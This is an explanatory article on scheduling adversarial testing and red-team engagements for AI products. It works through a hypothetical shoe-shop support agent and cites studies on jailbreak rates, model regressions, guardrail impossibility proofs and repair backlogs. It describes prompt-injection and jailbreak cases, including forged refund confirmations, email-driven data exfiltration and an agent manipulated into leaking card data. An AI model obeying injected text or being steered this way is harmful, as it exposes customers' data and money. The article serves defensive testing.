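# Continuous Adversarial Testing and Quarterly Red-Team Engagements in AI Product Development

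## What are continuous adversarial testing and scheduled red-team engagements?

Companies that build products on artificial intelligence (AI) attack those products themselves to find failures before customers or criminals do. An adversarial test is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system break its rules, leak data or take a harmful action. In continuous adversarial testing, a team runs these tests throughout development, whenever the product changes or at short intervals, mostly with automated tools. A red-team engagement is a larger, time-limited exercise in which a skilled team attacks the system within an agreed scope, perhaps for a week or two, and then reports what it found. A company might schedule one every quarter.

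The two practices share many techniques, and a company can do both. How much it needs of each depends on which flaws each one finds and how long a serious flaw goes unnoticed or unfixed.

### The parts of an AI product

A hypothetical online shoe shop has an AI support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that can interact with its environment and take self-directed actions toward a goal that comes from outside. Here the shop sets the goal, and the agent has six parts that can fail.

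| Part | In the support agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The large language model that writes the replies and chooses the actions; the shop rents it from an AI company | Believes a false story, or follows an instruction from the wrong person |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the shop's developers, which the model receives along with every email | Leaves a loophole, or contradicts itself |
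| Connected data | Order records, help pages, the mailbox | Contains other customers' details, or text that an attacker planted |
| Tools | Functions the model can call: find an order, send an email, pay a refund | Does something the developers never meant to allow |
| Permissions | Limits on the tools: whose orders, how much money | Reaches too far |
| Filters | Separate programs that screen emails coming in and replies going out | Lets a disguised attack through, or blocks an honest complaint |

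A model that falls for a lie does little damage if the refund tool can't pay out more than $50. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a support worker can issue refunds and gift cards, and some customers lie to or threaten the worker to get them. It assumes that the worker, human or AI, will sometimes give in, and relies on ordinary fixed-rule software to cap what each customer can get. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, shows what can happen without such limits. Researchers got a test AI travel agent to leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. The free booking was possible because the model could be fooled and also had permission to change prices.

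Testing the model is therefore different from testing the product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system, which it defines as one or more models plus the data inputs, software and interfaces around them. If the shoe shop reads its supplier's safety results, it learns something about only one row of the table.

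### How a change reaches customers

The shop's developers work in sprints, which are fixed periods of work that follow one another without a gap. Scrum.org's explainer *What is a Sprint?* sets the maximum length at one month. Developers make many code changes during a sprint. A code change is any edit to the product's files, whether it adds a new refund tool or rewords one sentence in the system prompt.

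Each change goes through an automated build pipeline, a series of programs that assembles the product from its files and tests it. NIST's reference model for secure development places control gates between the stages, and a version that fails a check does not advance to the next stage. A release gate is the gate before shipping when its check is a set of adversarial tests with a minimum passing score.

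The next environment is staging, a copy of the whole product with test accounts and test data. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) requires its teams to match staging to the live configuration, connect every integration and run penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) at agreed intervals. Production is the live product, with real customers and, in the shop's case, real money.

AI products complicate this route. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an update to the model or the prompt can change behaviour while the application code stays the same. If the supplier swaps in a new model version on Tuesday night, the agent that answers emails may behave differently on Wednesday, even though nothing went through the shop's pipeline to trigger a test.

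### Attacks, findings and audits

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to divert the system from its user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares this to phishing. In its example, a person asks an AI agent to answer their overnight emails, and one of the emails leads the agent to send the person's bank statements to a stranger. Under NIST's definition, the weakness comes from combining untrusted text with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include text that users type themselves, and calls injection through outside content "indirect".

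A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user, who might get the shop's agent to write threats by presenting them as lines for a play. Jailbreaks are harder to distinguish from prompt injection in a support agent, because a customer's email is both the request and untrusted content.

Models also vary from one run to the next, so an attack that fails once may work minutes later. OpenAI reports that an email attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers found in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing. A team that tries such an attack once has a 50% chance of missing the problem. Five independent tries cut that chance to about 3%. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming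 Methodologies* that this rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible, and that it means little unless the attacks suit the product. For example, tests of a banking chatbot should include attacks about banking.

A severe finding is a flaw that testers rate high or critical, based on the harm it allows and how easily an attacker can exploit it. Software security has a standard ten-point scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Under its current version, the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. Microsoft has a separate classification for AI flaws, which starts from the type of flaw and also considers how easy it is to exploit. For example, a rude reply from the shoe shop's agent would rate low, while an email that lets any stranger collect refunds would be severe.

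The term "red teaming" means different things in general security and in AI. For security in general, NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes, which is a large undertaking. For AI, NIST's definition requires only a structured testing effort to find flaws, often by adversarial methods, so a script that runs at every code change could qualify. "Engagement" is therefore a safer word for an exercise with a scope, an end date and a report. Ahmad and colleagues call much the same thing a campaign.

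An external audit is an examination by people outside the developer's organisation. It may include a red-team engagement, or it may consist only of reading test records and interviewing staff, without any attacks on the system.

### Frequency, method and independence

Planning adversarial tests involves three separate choices: how often the attacks happen, whether software or people carry them out, and whether the attackers work for the developer. In conversation, people tend to combine these choices, using "continuous testing" to mean scripts run by the company's own staff and "red team" to mean outside human experts who test once a quarter. Ahmad and colleagues already treat method (manual, automated or mixed) separately from who does the testing, and frequency is separate from both.

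A quarterly exercise can be entirely internal. The shoe shop's two security engineers could spend the first week of each quarter doing nothing but attacking the support agent. The undivided time would let them test in more depth, though they would still lack independence. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using internal teams where legal or intellectual-property concerns make outside access impractical.

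Outsiders can test year-round without a scheduled engagement. OpenAI, for example, runs a bug bounty that pays independent researchers for demonstrating realistic attacks that could expose users' data. Testing can also combine automated and human methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a red-team process in which an AI model generates attack prompts at scale and human specialists then look for what the tools missed.

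Keeping the choices separate matters most when comparing results. If an outside firm's quarterly engagement finds a flaw that a company's nightly script missed, the firm may have succeeded because it was independent, because human testers were more inventive than the script, or because they spent a week concentrating on the problem. The comparison alone doesn't show which. A company that concludes it needs outsiders may be paying them to find flaws its own engineers could have found with a free week.

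### One flaw from start to finish

The shoe shop's agent issues refunds only after the warehouse has registered the returned parcel, and customers complain that this is slow. A developer adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent to treat a parcel as returned if an email includes a forwarded confirmation from the warehouse. But anyone can type something that looks like a forwarded confirmation.

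| Date | Event | What it does to the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Introduced: the developer edits the system prompt | Nothing yet, since no customer can reach the flaw |
| 5 March | Released: the new version goes into production | Detection delay begins |
| 14 April | Discovered: a tester gets a refund for shoes still in the box at home | Detection delay ends at 40 days; remediation time begins |
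| 24 April | Fixed: the refund tool now checks the warehouse's own records | Remediation time ends at 10 days |
| 27 April | Retested: the tester repeats the attack with several variations, and all fail | Confirms that the clock stopped on 24 April |

Detection delay is the time from a flaw reaching users to the developer discovering it. Remediation time runs from discovery to a working fix in the live product. The window of exposure is the sum of the two, which is 50 days here.

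The three days before release don't count toward the window. If a test in staging had caught the flaw on 3 March and the shop had held the release until the flaw was fixed, there would have been no window, however long the repair took. An attacker's discovery doesn't end the window. A thief who finds the trick on 10 March has 45 days to use it. The fix also has to work. If the tester had got another refund on 27 April with a reworded email, the flaw would still have been open.

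In a similar real case, described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, security researchers rebuilt a customer-service agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for making agents, and got it to email them customer records. They reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft, which rated the flaw critical, confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. Zenity retested it the next day. The published dates begin with the report, so they give the remediation time but not the detection delay, which is how long the weakness had been live before anyone told Microsoft. Zenity also suspected that the fix mainly blocked the specific wording it had used, which is a good reason to retest with variations.

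### The case for each approach

Continuous testing is fast and easy to repeat. *REPRO* (2026) presents an automated attack tool that needs a median of 24 queries to the target for each behaviour it tests. A development team can run it at every model update or prompt edit. The tool saves successful attacks as a regression suite, which it replays against later versions to check whether past failures have come back. With so few queries needed, the shoe shop could have attacked its agent as a routine test between 2 and 5 March. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to scale, and few shops would hire a team to test one sentence in a prompt. OpenAI wants to use an in-house cycle of attacks and repairs for its Atlas browser to find exploits before outsiders do and ship mitigations faster. It can also inspect the internals of its own models, which a shop with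 a rented model cannot do.

Repeating tests doesn't help their designers think of new attacks, though. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red teaming, even when automated, covers only the attackers its designers foresaw, and recommends monitoring the live product.

Scheduled engagements are useful partly because human specialists catch attacks that tools miss, particularly those that take several steps or depend on context, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Testers with a fresh perspective can also find problems that a script would catch only if someone had already thought to check for them. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI then built automated evaluations from the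 finding. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests.

An engagement also gives managers a date by which somebody must look at the whole product and a report that somebody must answer, which is harder to ignore than a failing line in a nightly log. The same framework suggests that companies in regulated industries can add records of the exercise and the repairs to their safety case and risk register. A report from an outside team raises less suspicion of a conflict of interest. Besides the exercise itself, Ahmad and colleagues want thresholds set by someone outside the company and a practice of holding people accountable for the risks that testers find.

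## Why does the result of a red-team exercise go out of date?

A red-team report describes how one version of a product held up against the attack techniques its testers knew at the time. It goes out of date when the developer changes the product, when a supplier changes the model inside it, or when attackers learn something new. A team can retest as soon as the product or model changes, but it gets no such signal when a new attack technique appears, so it needs to try new attacks even when it has changed nothing.

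### Changes to the product

Suppose an outside team attacks the shoe shop's agent in the last week of February and finds nothing severe. On 2 March the developer adds the sentence about forwarded warehouse confirmations. From then on, the February report describes an agent with different refund rules from the one in use.

Other parts of the agent can change too. If the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, a thief can try to redirect someone else's shoes, which was impossible in February. If it lets the agent read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the model. If it raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, a trick that the testers rated as minor may become severe, even though the trick itself hasn't changed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* adds that new documents in a search index can weaken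 a defence that worked at launch, and recommends testing index updates for planted text and permission errors.

Even a very small change to the prompt can alter a red-team result. Many models come with a template that automatically puts today's date in the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, a different plausible date stopped 15–32% of the jailbreaks they had reproduced. A developer who reruns an old attack on a different day could see it fail and assume someone has fixed the flaw. None of the eleven evaluation tools the researchers audited holds the date constant by default.

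A test at the moment of change has less ground to cover, because the developer knows what is new. It can also catch a flaw before any customer meets it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends running each update against a stored set of requests and a fresh set. It also gives a simple measure of how much an update changed:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version of the system chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose differently. If the shop replays 500 stored emails and the outcome changes on 15 of them, D is 3%, and someone should read those 15. Some may be improvements. D does not count a request that both versions answer, even if the new answer leaks a home address, so the shop has to check the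 content separately.

### Changes to the model underneath

When a supplier replaces the model, the newer one isn't always harder to attack. Three studies from 2026 compared successive versions.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 prompts from 26 professional red teamers, and human raters judged how harmful the replies were. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models with two automated attack methods, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

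| Study | Models, oldest first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% |
| | Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% |
| | Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% |
| Mitra | Gemma 1, 2, 3, 4 | 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7%, 12.3% |
| Franco | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 5.76%, 2.72%, 8.19% |

Each study has a weakness. Ford and colleagues used 17 raters in the first round and 12 in the second, so differences between the panels could explain part of the change between rounds. Their paper also gives two conflicting sets of first-round rates for several models, though GPT and Claude get worse on either set. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, though every run against Gemma 3 did better than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Franco used a newer attacker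 model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, and therefore stands by the direction of the change but not its size.

 

Averages can also hide rises and falls in the success rates of particular kinds of attack. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of one-shot persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while that of tree-search attacks on child safety fell from about 10% to 5.5%.

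A new model also needs to be tested with new attacks. When Mitra replayed attacks that the search had developed against other generations, only 4.5–6.7% succeeded against Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% of those developed against Gemma 3 itself. A team that upgraded to Gemma 3 and reran only its regression suite would have seen a low success rate and missed most of the model's vulnerability.

How well an old red-team result still applies depends on what the supplier has changed in the model since the test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 small models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared a base model (the product of the long first stage of training) and differed only in the order of examples in later training, the prompts' success rates on the two models had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is the maximum.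 For pairs with separate base models trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. The most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with a shared base model, but in only 27% of pairs with separate ones. A commercial supplier's update usually changes more than the order of examples, so the correlation between its old and new models is probably lower than 0.984.

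There is also evidence that models are steadily improving. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. Suppliers may have trained those models against the published methods, in which case the finding is weak evidence of how well the models resist unpublished attacks.

Some apparent regressions are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misbehaviour rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. In 1,000 attempts, that would be an increase from 4 failures to 9, which chance could easily produce. Testing the same version twice shows how much the rate varies when the model hasn't changed.

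### New attacks on an unchanged product

In August 2026, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported a new technique that got past the safeguards of both models. A company with a product built on either model could have passed a red-team exercise in July that didn't include this attack.

Attack tools improve as well. Franco changed attacker models between rounds, some months apart, because the first was no longer the strongest available.

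Rerunning the regression suite doesn't help here. Zahran and colleagues found that reruns gave byte-for-byte identical output when the date and the rest of the setup were fixed and the model always chose its most likely next word. Commercial products usually allow more randomness, but old attacks on an unchanged product still mostly get the same answers. Testers need attacks they haven't tried on it before.

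### Vassilev's theorem

Some researchers have asked whether good enough guardrails could end this search. Apostol Vassilev of NIST concludes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt (Vassilev, 2026). The proof is in a preprint with the same title (Vassilev, 2025).

The proof starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner's policy divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the program can verify the proof. This representation assumes that every decision the system makes is a computation.

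The proof also requires infinitely many forbidden prompts. An attacker can always make a longer one by putting a harmless request about the weather, followed by "Ignore this", in front of an existing forbidden prompt. The new prompt still asks for the forbidden thing.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

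1. Pick a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, shortest first. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
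4. This program can be short. It has to contain the number n, but writing down one million takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program stays the same size whatever n is. For a large enough n, the program is much shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would be a short program that outputs x, just after the checker had verified that no short program can. So it never stops, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

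Vassilev applies the argument to real systems in a further theorem. A real model can take in only a finite amount of text at once, called its context window, but Vassilev points out that these windows are still far too large for anyone to test every prompt that fits.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the unprovable statements alone. The statements concern the length of programs, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing how long a program must be to output it. For example, the proof also applies to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, even though no prompt can get through it.

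Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give more exact conditions for a related result. They consider filters on a model's output and assume that the model can produce any finite string. A filter can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for certain idealised policies, such as one that depends on what code will do when it runs. Exact enforcement is possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length. It is also possible for some rules about actions, such as the shoe shop's $50 cap on refunds, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it.

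*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If the space of prompts has no gaps, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways can't make every output safe. The computer-checked proof doesn't cover safety training, hard blocklists or output filters.

Even if every useful set of guardrails has a bypass, Vassilev's theorem doesn't establish how hard that bypass is to find or how soon somebody will find it. The theorem applies equally to a product that a teenager could break in an afternoon and one that could withstand a government team for a year. It therefore gives a company a reason to keep testing after a clean result, but doesn't help it choose between weekly and quarterly tests.

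NIST presented the proof in June 2026 as support for moving away from a "one and done" approach to security. It also said that developers can still harden their systems until they are difficult to exploit, and that the proof does not provide a method of attack. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. How much testing this takes depends on who wants to attack the product and what they could gain.

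### When a result ages slowly

A company with a stable product has a good argument for periodic testing. Suppose the shoe shop rents a fixed version of its model, edits the system prompt twice a year and rarely touches the agent's tools or data. Most of what the testers learned in February will probably still be true in May. The shop should test after each prompt edit, but a nightly run of the same attacks between edits would add little. An engagement every few months could be enough to bring in new techniques, especially if the agent can't give away much money or data.

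This argument depends on the shop knowing that its supplier has changed nothing. A small set of test prompts might help the shop check. Chang and colleagues found that a random set of 50 jailbreak prompts was enough to identify, 98% of the time, which of 75 base models a model came from. If a similar set worked on commercial models, the shop could run it regularly to detect an unannounced new base model. It would be much less likely to notice an update that kept the base model and changed only the later training.

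## How does the testing interval change the time a severe flaw stays open?

More frequent testing shortens the detection delay but not the repair time. With the illustrative numbers below, moving from quarterly to daily testing shortens the average window of exposure by about 49 days. That is most of the window for a company that repairs severe flaws in three days, but only a fifth of it for a company that takes six months.

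### The history of the idea

In his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) used the term "window of exposure" for the period from when a flaw first exists until users install the patch. He divided it into five phases. At first nobody knows about the flaw, then a few people do, then everybody does. In the fourth phase somebody publishes a tool that exploits it automatically, and in the fifth the maker issues a patch, which users gradually install. Schneier pictured the risk as a curve that rises with the number of people who can exploit the flaw, and said the goal was to shrink the area under the curve.

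The last phase could take a long time. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) used three case studies to show that systems stayed vulnerable long after fixes existed. But the shoe shop runs the only copy of its agent, so a working fix protects every customer as soon as it goes live.

The practice of adding detection time to repair time has a separate origin. Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, recalls in Times Higher Education that he and a companion concluded that a network is secure if its protection holds for longer than the defenders need to detect an attack and react. In the talk *To Design Securely, You Have to be Able to Measure Your Security*, exposure time is detection time plus reaction time. This is measured from when an intruder acts rather than from when the flaw goes live.

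### The average detection delay

Suppose severe flaws reach users at random times, and a team runs a test every T days. Each test finds a given flaw with probability p, and a miss in one test makes a miss in the next no more or less likely. The average delay has two parts:

1. The flaw waits for its first test. It might go live just after a test or just before one, so the wait averages T/2.
2. The first test may miss it. Finding a flaw takes 1/p tests on average, just as rolling a six takes six rolls on average. That means 1/p − 1 misses, and each one costs another T days.

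Together they give the mean detection delay, D:

D = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The mean window of exposure is D + R, where R is the mean remediation time.

The first part is a standard result in reliability engineering. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives T/2 for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. Similarly, an AI product with a hidden flaw seems fine until someone needs it to work or checks it.

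Here is the formula applied to three schedules:

| Schedule | T (days) | p | Mean detection delay (days) | Flaws still hidden after 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly engagement | 91 | 0.8 | 68.25 | 20% |
| Test every two-week sprint | 14 | 0.3 | 39.7 | 10% |
| Daily automated test | 1 | 0.05 | 19.5 | 1% |

The values of p are assumptions, based on a guess that specialists working for a week or two will find far more per attempt than a script that runs overnight. If the guess is wrong, the daily test still has a shorter average delay than the quarterly engagement as long as it has at least a 1.5% chance of finding a given flaw each day. The sprint test needs about a 19% chance each sprint. Even if the quarterly engagement found every flaw, its average delay would be 45.5 days, because flaws would still have to wait for the next engagement.

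The formula also treats a test as instantaneous. If an outside team takes two weeks to attack the product and another to write its report, some findings will reach the developer later than the table shows.

Timing tests to coincide with releases shortens the delay further. If the shop releases once per sprint and tests each version just before it ships, there is no delay before a new flaw's first test, and the mean delay falls to T(1/p − 1), or 32.7 days for the sprint schedule. The 30% of flaws that the first test catches never reach users, provided the shop holds the release until it has fixed them.

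Tests also cost money. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* defines the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checks plus the expected loss from undetected failures. For regular checks that never miss, the textbook gives an approximate answer:

T = √(2c₁μ/c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of one check, c₂ is the loss for each day a failure goes unnoticed, and μ is the average time until a failure. If a check costs $100, a hidden failure costs $100 a day, and failures occur every 50 days on average, the best interval is 10 days. The best interval is proportional to the square root of c₁, so a check that costs a hundredth as much should run ten times as often.

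The best interval is shorter when tests can miss the flaw. If each test has a 30% chance of finding it (p = 0.3), using the delay formula above in the same calculation gives a best interval of about 4 days instead of 10. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the harder general problem, in which checks can miss failures and also take time.

### Adding the repair time

The same saving of 48.75 days matters more or less depending on R:

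| Schedule | Window if R = 3 days | Window if R = 36 days | Window if R = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 71.25 | 104.25 | 248.25 |
| Each sprint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 219.7 |
| Daily | 22.5 | 55.5 | 199.5 |
| Reduction from quarterly to daily | 68% | 47% | 20% |

If a company takes 180 days to repair a flaw, the average flaw stays open for about half a year even if a perfect tool tests every minute. Keeping quarterly engagements but cutting repair time to 36 days would reduce the average time open from 248 days to 104, a reduction about three times as large as daily testing would bring. If repairs already take only three days, more frequent testing helps more than faster repairs, because there is almost no repair time left to cut.

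### When the same test keeps missing the same flaw

The weakest assumption so far is that each run has an independent chance of finding a flaw. Under that assumption, a daily suite with a 5% chance per run finds 99% of flaws within 91 days. In practice, each night's run mostly repeats the previous night's attacks. If the shop's suite has no attacks hidden in image attachments, every run will miss a flaw in how the agent reads images.

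Even a milder version of this problem lengthens the delay. Suppose the daily suite has p = 0.09 for half of all flaws and p = 0.01 for the other half. The average is still 5%, but the easier flaws take about 11 days to find and the harder ones about 100, so the mean delay is 55 days instead of 19.5. A team that knows only its suite's average detection rate will underestimate its delay.

Now suppose the suite can see 60% of flaws and is blind to the other 40%. Used alone, it would never find the second group, and the mean delay would be infinite. If the blind spot has to wait for the quarterly engagement, the mean is:

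0.6 × 19.5 + 0.4 × 68.25 = 39 days

(The true figure is about two days lower, since the quarterly team will sometimes find a visible flaw before the suite does.)

Engineers who maintain emergency shutdown valves have the same problem. Closing a valve completely can stop the whole plant, so operators often close it only slightly to check whether it is stuck. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen combine this frequent partial test with a rare full one, and their formula has the same form as the sum above. In one of their examples, the partial test reveals 80% of dangerous failures and runs about every two months, while the full test runs once a year. By their formula, a failure stays hidden for about 61 days on average. The 20% of failures that only the full test can reveal account for 60% of that time.

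They also point out that "coverage" can mean either the share of failures that a test can reveal or the probability that one run reveals a failure that is present. The two are easy to confuse in a sales conversation. A tool with "60% coverage" in the second sense will find nearly everything within a few runs, while a tool with 60% coverage in the first sense will keep finding the same 60% however often it runs.

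For the shop, flaws the suite can't detect account for 27.3 days of the 39-day mean delay, so running the suite every hour would cut the mean only to about 28 days. If the shop cut engagements from four a year to two because it had the daily suite, the mean would rise to 66 days, almost what it was with quarterly engagements and no suite. Rausand and Lundteigen report that some industrial plants add partial tests to improve safety, while others add them so that they can do the full test less often.

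### The chance that an attacker gets there first

A long window does no harm if nobody finds the flaw. Suppose attackers discover any given flaw at a constant rate, on average once in 200 days. The chance that they find it within a window of W days is:

1 − e^(−W/200)

where e is about 2.718. With a 36-day repair time, quarterly testing gives a window of about 104 days and a 41% chance of discovery by an attacker. Daily testing gives 55.5 days and 24%. These figures treat every window as average. Allowing for the spread of short and long windows lowers the first to about 39% and hardly changes the second.

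In the daily-testing case, about 9 of the 24 percentage points fall before the company's own testers find the flaw, and the other 15 fall during the repair. A team in that position would help its customers more by speeding up repairs, or by switching off the affected feature in the meantime, than by improving its tests.

The benefit also depends on how fast the attackers are:

| Attackers find a flaw on average once in | 104-day window | 55.5-day window |
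|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 99% | 94% |
| 200 days | 41% | 24% |
| 2,000 days | 5% | 3% |

Both schedules fail nearly every time against very fast attackers. Daily testing with a 36-day repair time is far from enough for a product that skilled people probe every week.

But real attackers don't work at a constant rate, and the rate can jump when a flaw becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites earlier research by Bilge and Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers used before they were disclosed. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by as much as 100,000 times. In the shoe shop example, disclosure would be a thief posting the forwarded-confirmation trick on a forum.

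*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of spread, in which each active attacker attracts others. In its baseline example, the number of attackers on a flaw grows at a net rate of 0.15 per unit of time. The defender's discovery rate of 0.25 and spare repair capacity of 0.20 both exceed that growth, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average before it is fixed. When attack, discovery and repair all become twice as fast, as they might with AI, the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55. This exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the average number of exploits becomes infinite.

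Most flaws in the model suffer a limited number of exploits, but the average is infinite because a few flaws stay hidden so long that a huge number of attackers come to exploit them. Endless exponential growth in attackers is unrealistic for most products, and Cosandal and colleagues also give a version in which interest in a flaw fades. But if attackers do share what they find, a few very long windows can do more damage than many average ones. In that case, the mean windows understate how much worse it is for a schedule to leave 20% of flaws hidden after 91 days than to leave 1%.

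### How a repair backlog builds up

So far R has been a fixed number. In a real team it depends on how much work is waiting, and testing creates work.

By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of open findings in a stable system equals the rate at which findings arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If a team receives 6 severe findings a quarter and each stays open for half a quarter, it has 3 open on average.

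A team that can fix 8 findings a quarter can complete about one repair every 11 days, but a new finding often has to wait behind others because findings come in clumps and some repairs are hard. In the standard queue that Cosandal and colleagues use, mean remediation time is one divided by the spare capacity. If 6 findings arrive each quarter, that is 1/(8 − 6), or half a quarter, about 45 days. A seventh finding per quarter would double it to 91 days.

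Switching from quarterly to daily testing can temporarily overload the team that fixes flaws. With 6 new flaws a quarter, the shop has an average of 4.5 undiscovered flaws under quarterly testing and would have about 1.3 under daily testing. The switch therefore uncovers roughly 3 extra flaws, most of them within weeks, on top of the usual 6. The team then has about 9 flaws to fix in a quarter when it can fix 8, so repairs slow down just when management expects an improvement.

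Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, separates this temporary shock from the permanent load, which depends on how fast new flaws enter the product. His model also includes flaws that disappear before anyone finds them, such as when a developer rewrites the feature. Faster testing catches some of these flaws first, so it can also raise the permanent load slightly. He adds that an overloaded team gets worse at sorting urgent findings from trivial ones, which would lengthen the time severe flaws stay open.

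If findings permanently outnumber repairs, R has no stable value. A team that can fix 8 severe findings a quarter but receives 12 falls 4 further behind each quarter:

| End of quarter | Open findings | Wait for a new finding that joins the back of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 46 days |
| 2 | 8 | 91 days |
| 3 | 12 | 137 days |
| 4 | 16 | 182 days |

After a year, this team is in the right-hand column of the repair table, where daily testing shortens the time a severe flaw stays open by only 20%. Further testing adds to the team's backlog of unrepaired flaws.

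Overload seems to be common in ordinary software. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined public issue trackers. About 94% of new issues in a sample from the Apache open-source projects, and nearly all in a sample from Mozilla, joined queues where work was arriving at least as fast as people finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking ones. Backlog sizes also followed Little's law fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.83. The samples include all sorts of issues from volunteer and corporate projects, so the percentages may not apply to severe flaws in AI products.

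An overloaded team can still fix its most severe findings quickly by starting with them. If 3 of the 12 quarterly findings are critical, a team that always fixes those first will close them soon after they are found, while the other 9 pile up. In Stucke's model of the Apache queue, the benefit depends heavily on how much capacity the team reserves for critical items. Reserving about 20% gave a mean repair time of 640 days, far longer than the 265 days Apache actually took, because critical items used nearly all of the reserved capacity. Reserving 25% cut the mean to 137.5 days, and reserving 36% cut it to 47 days.

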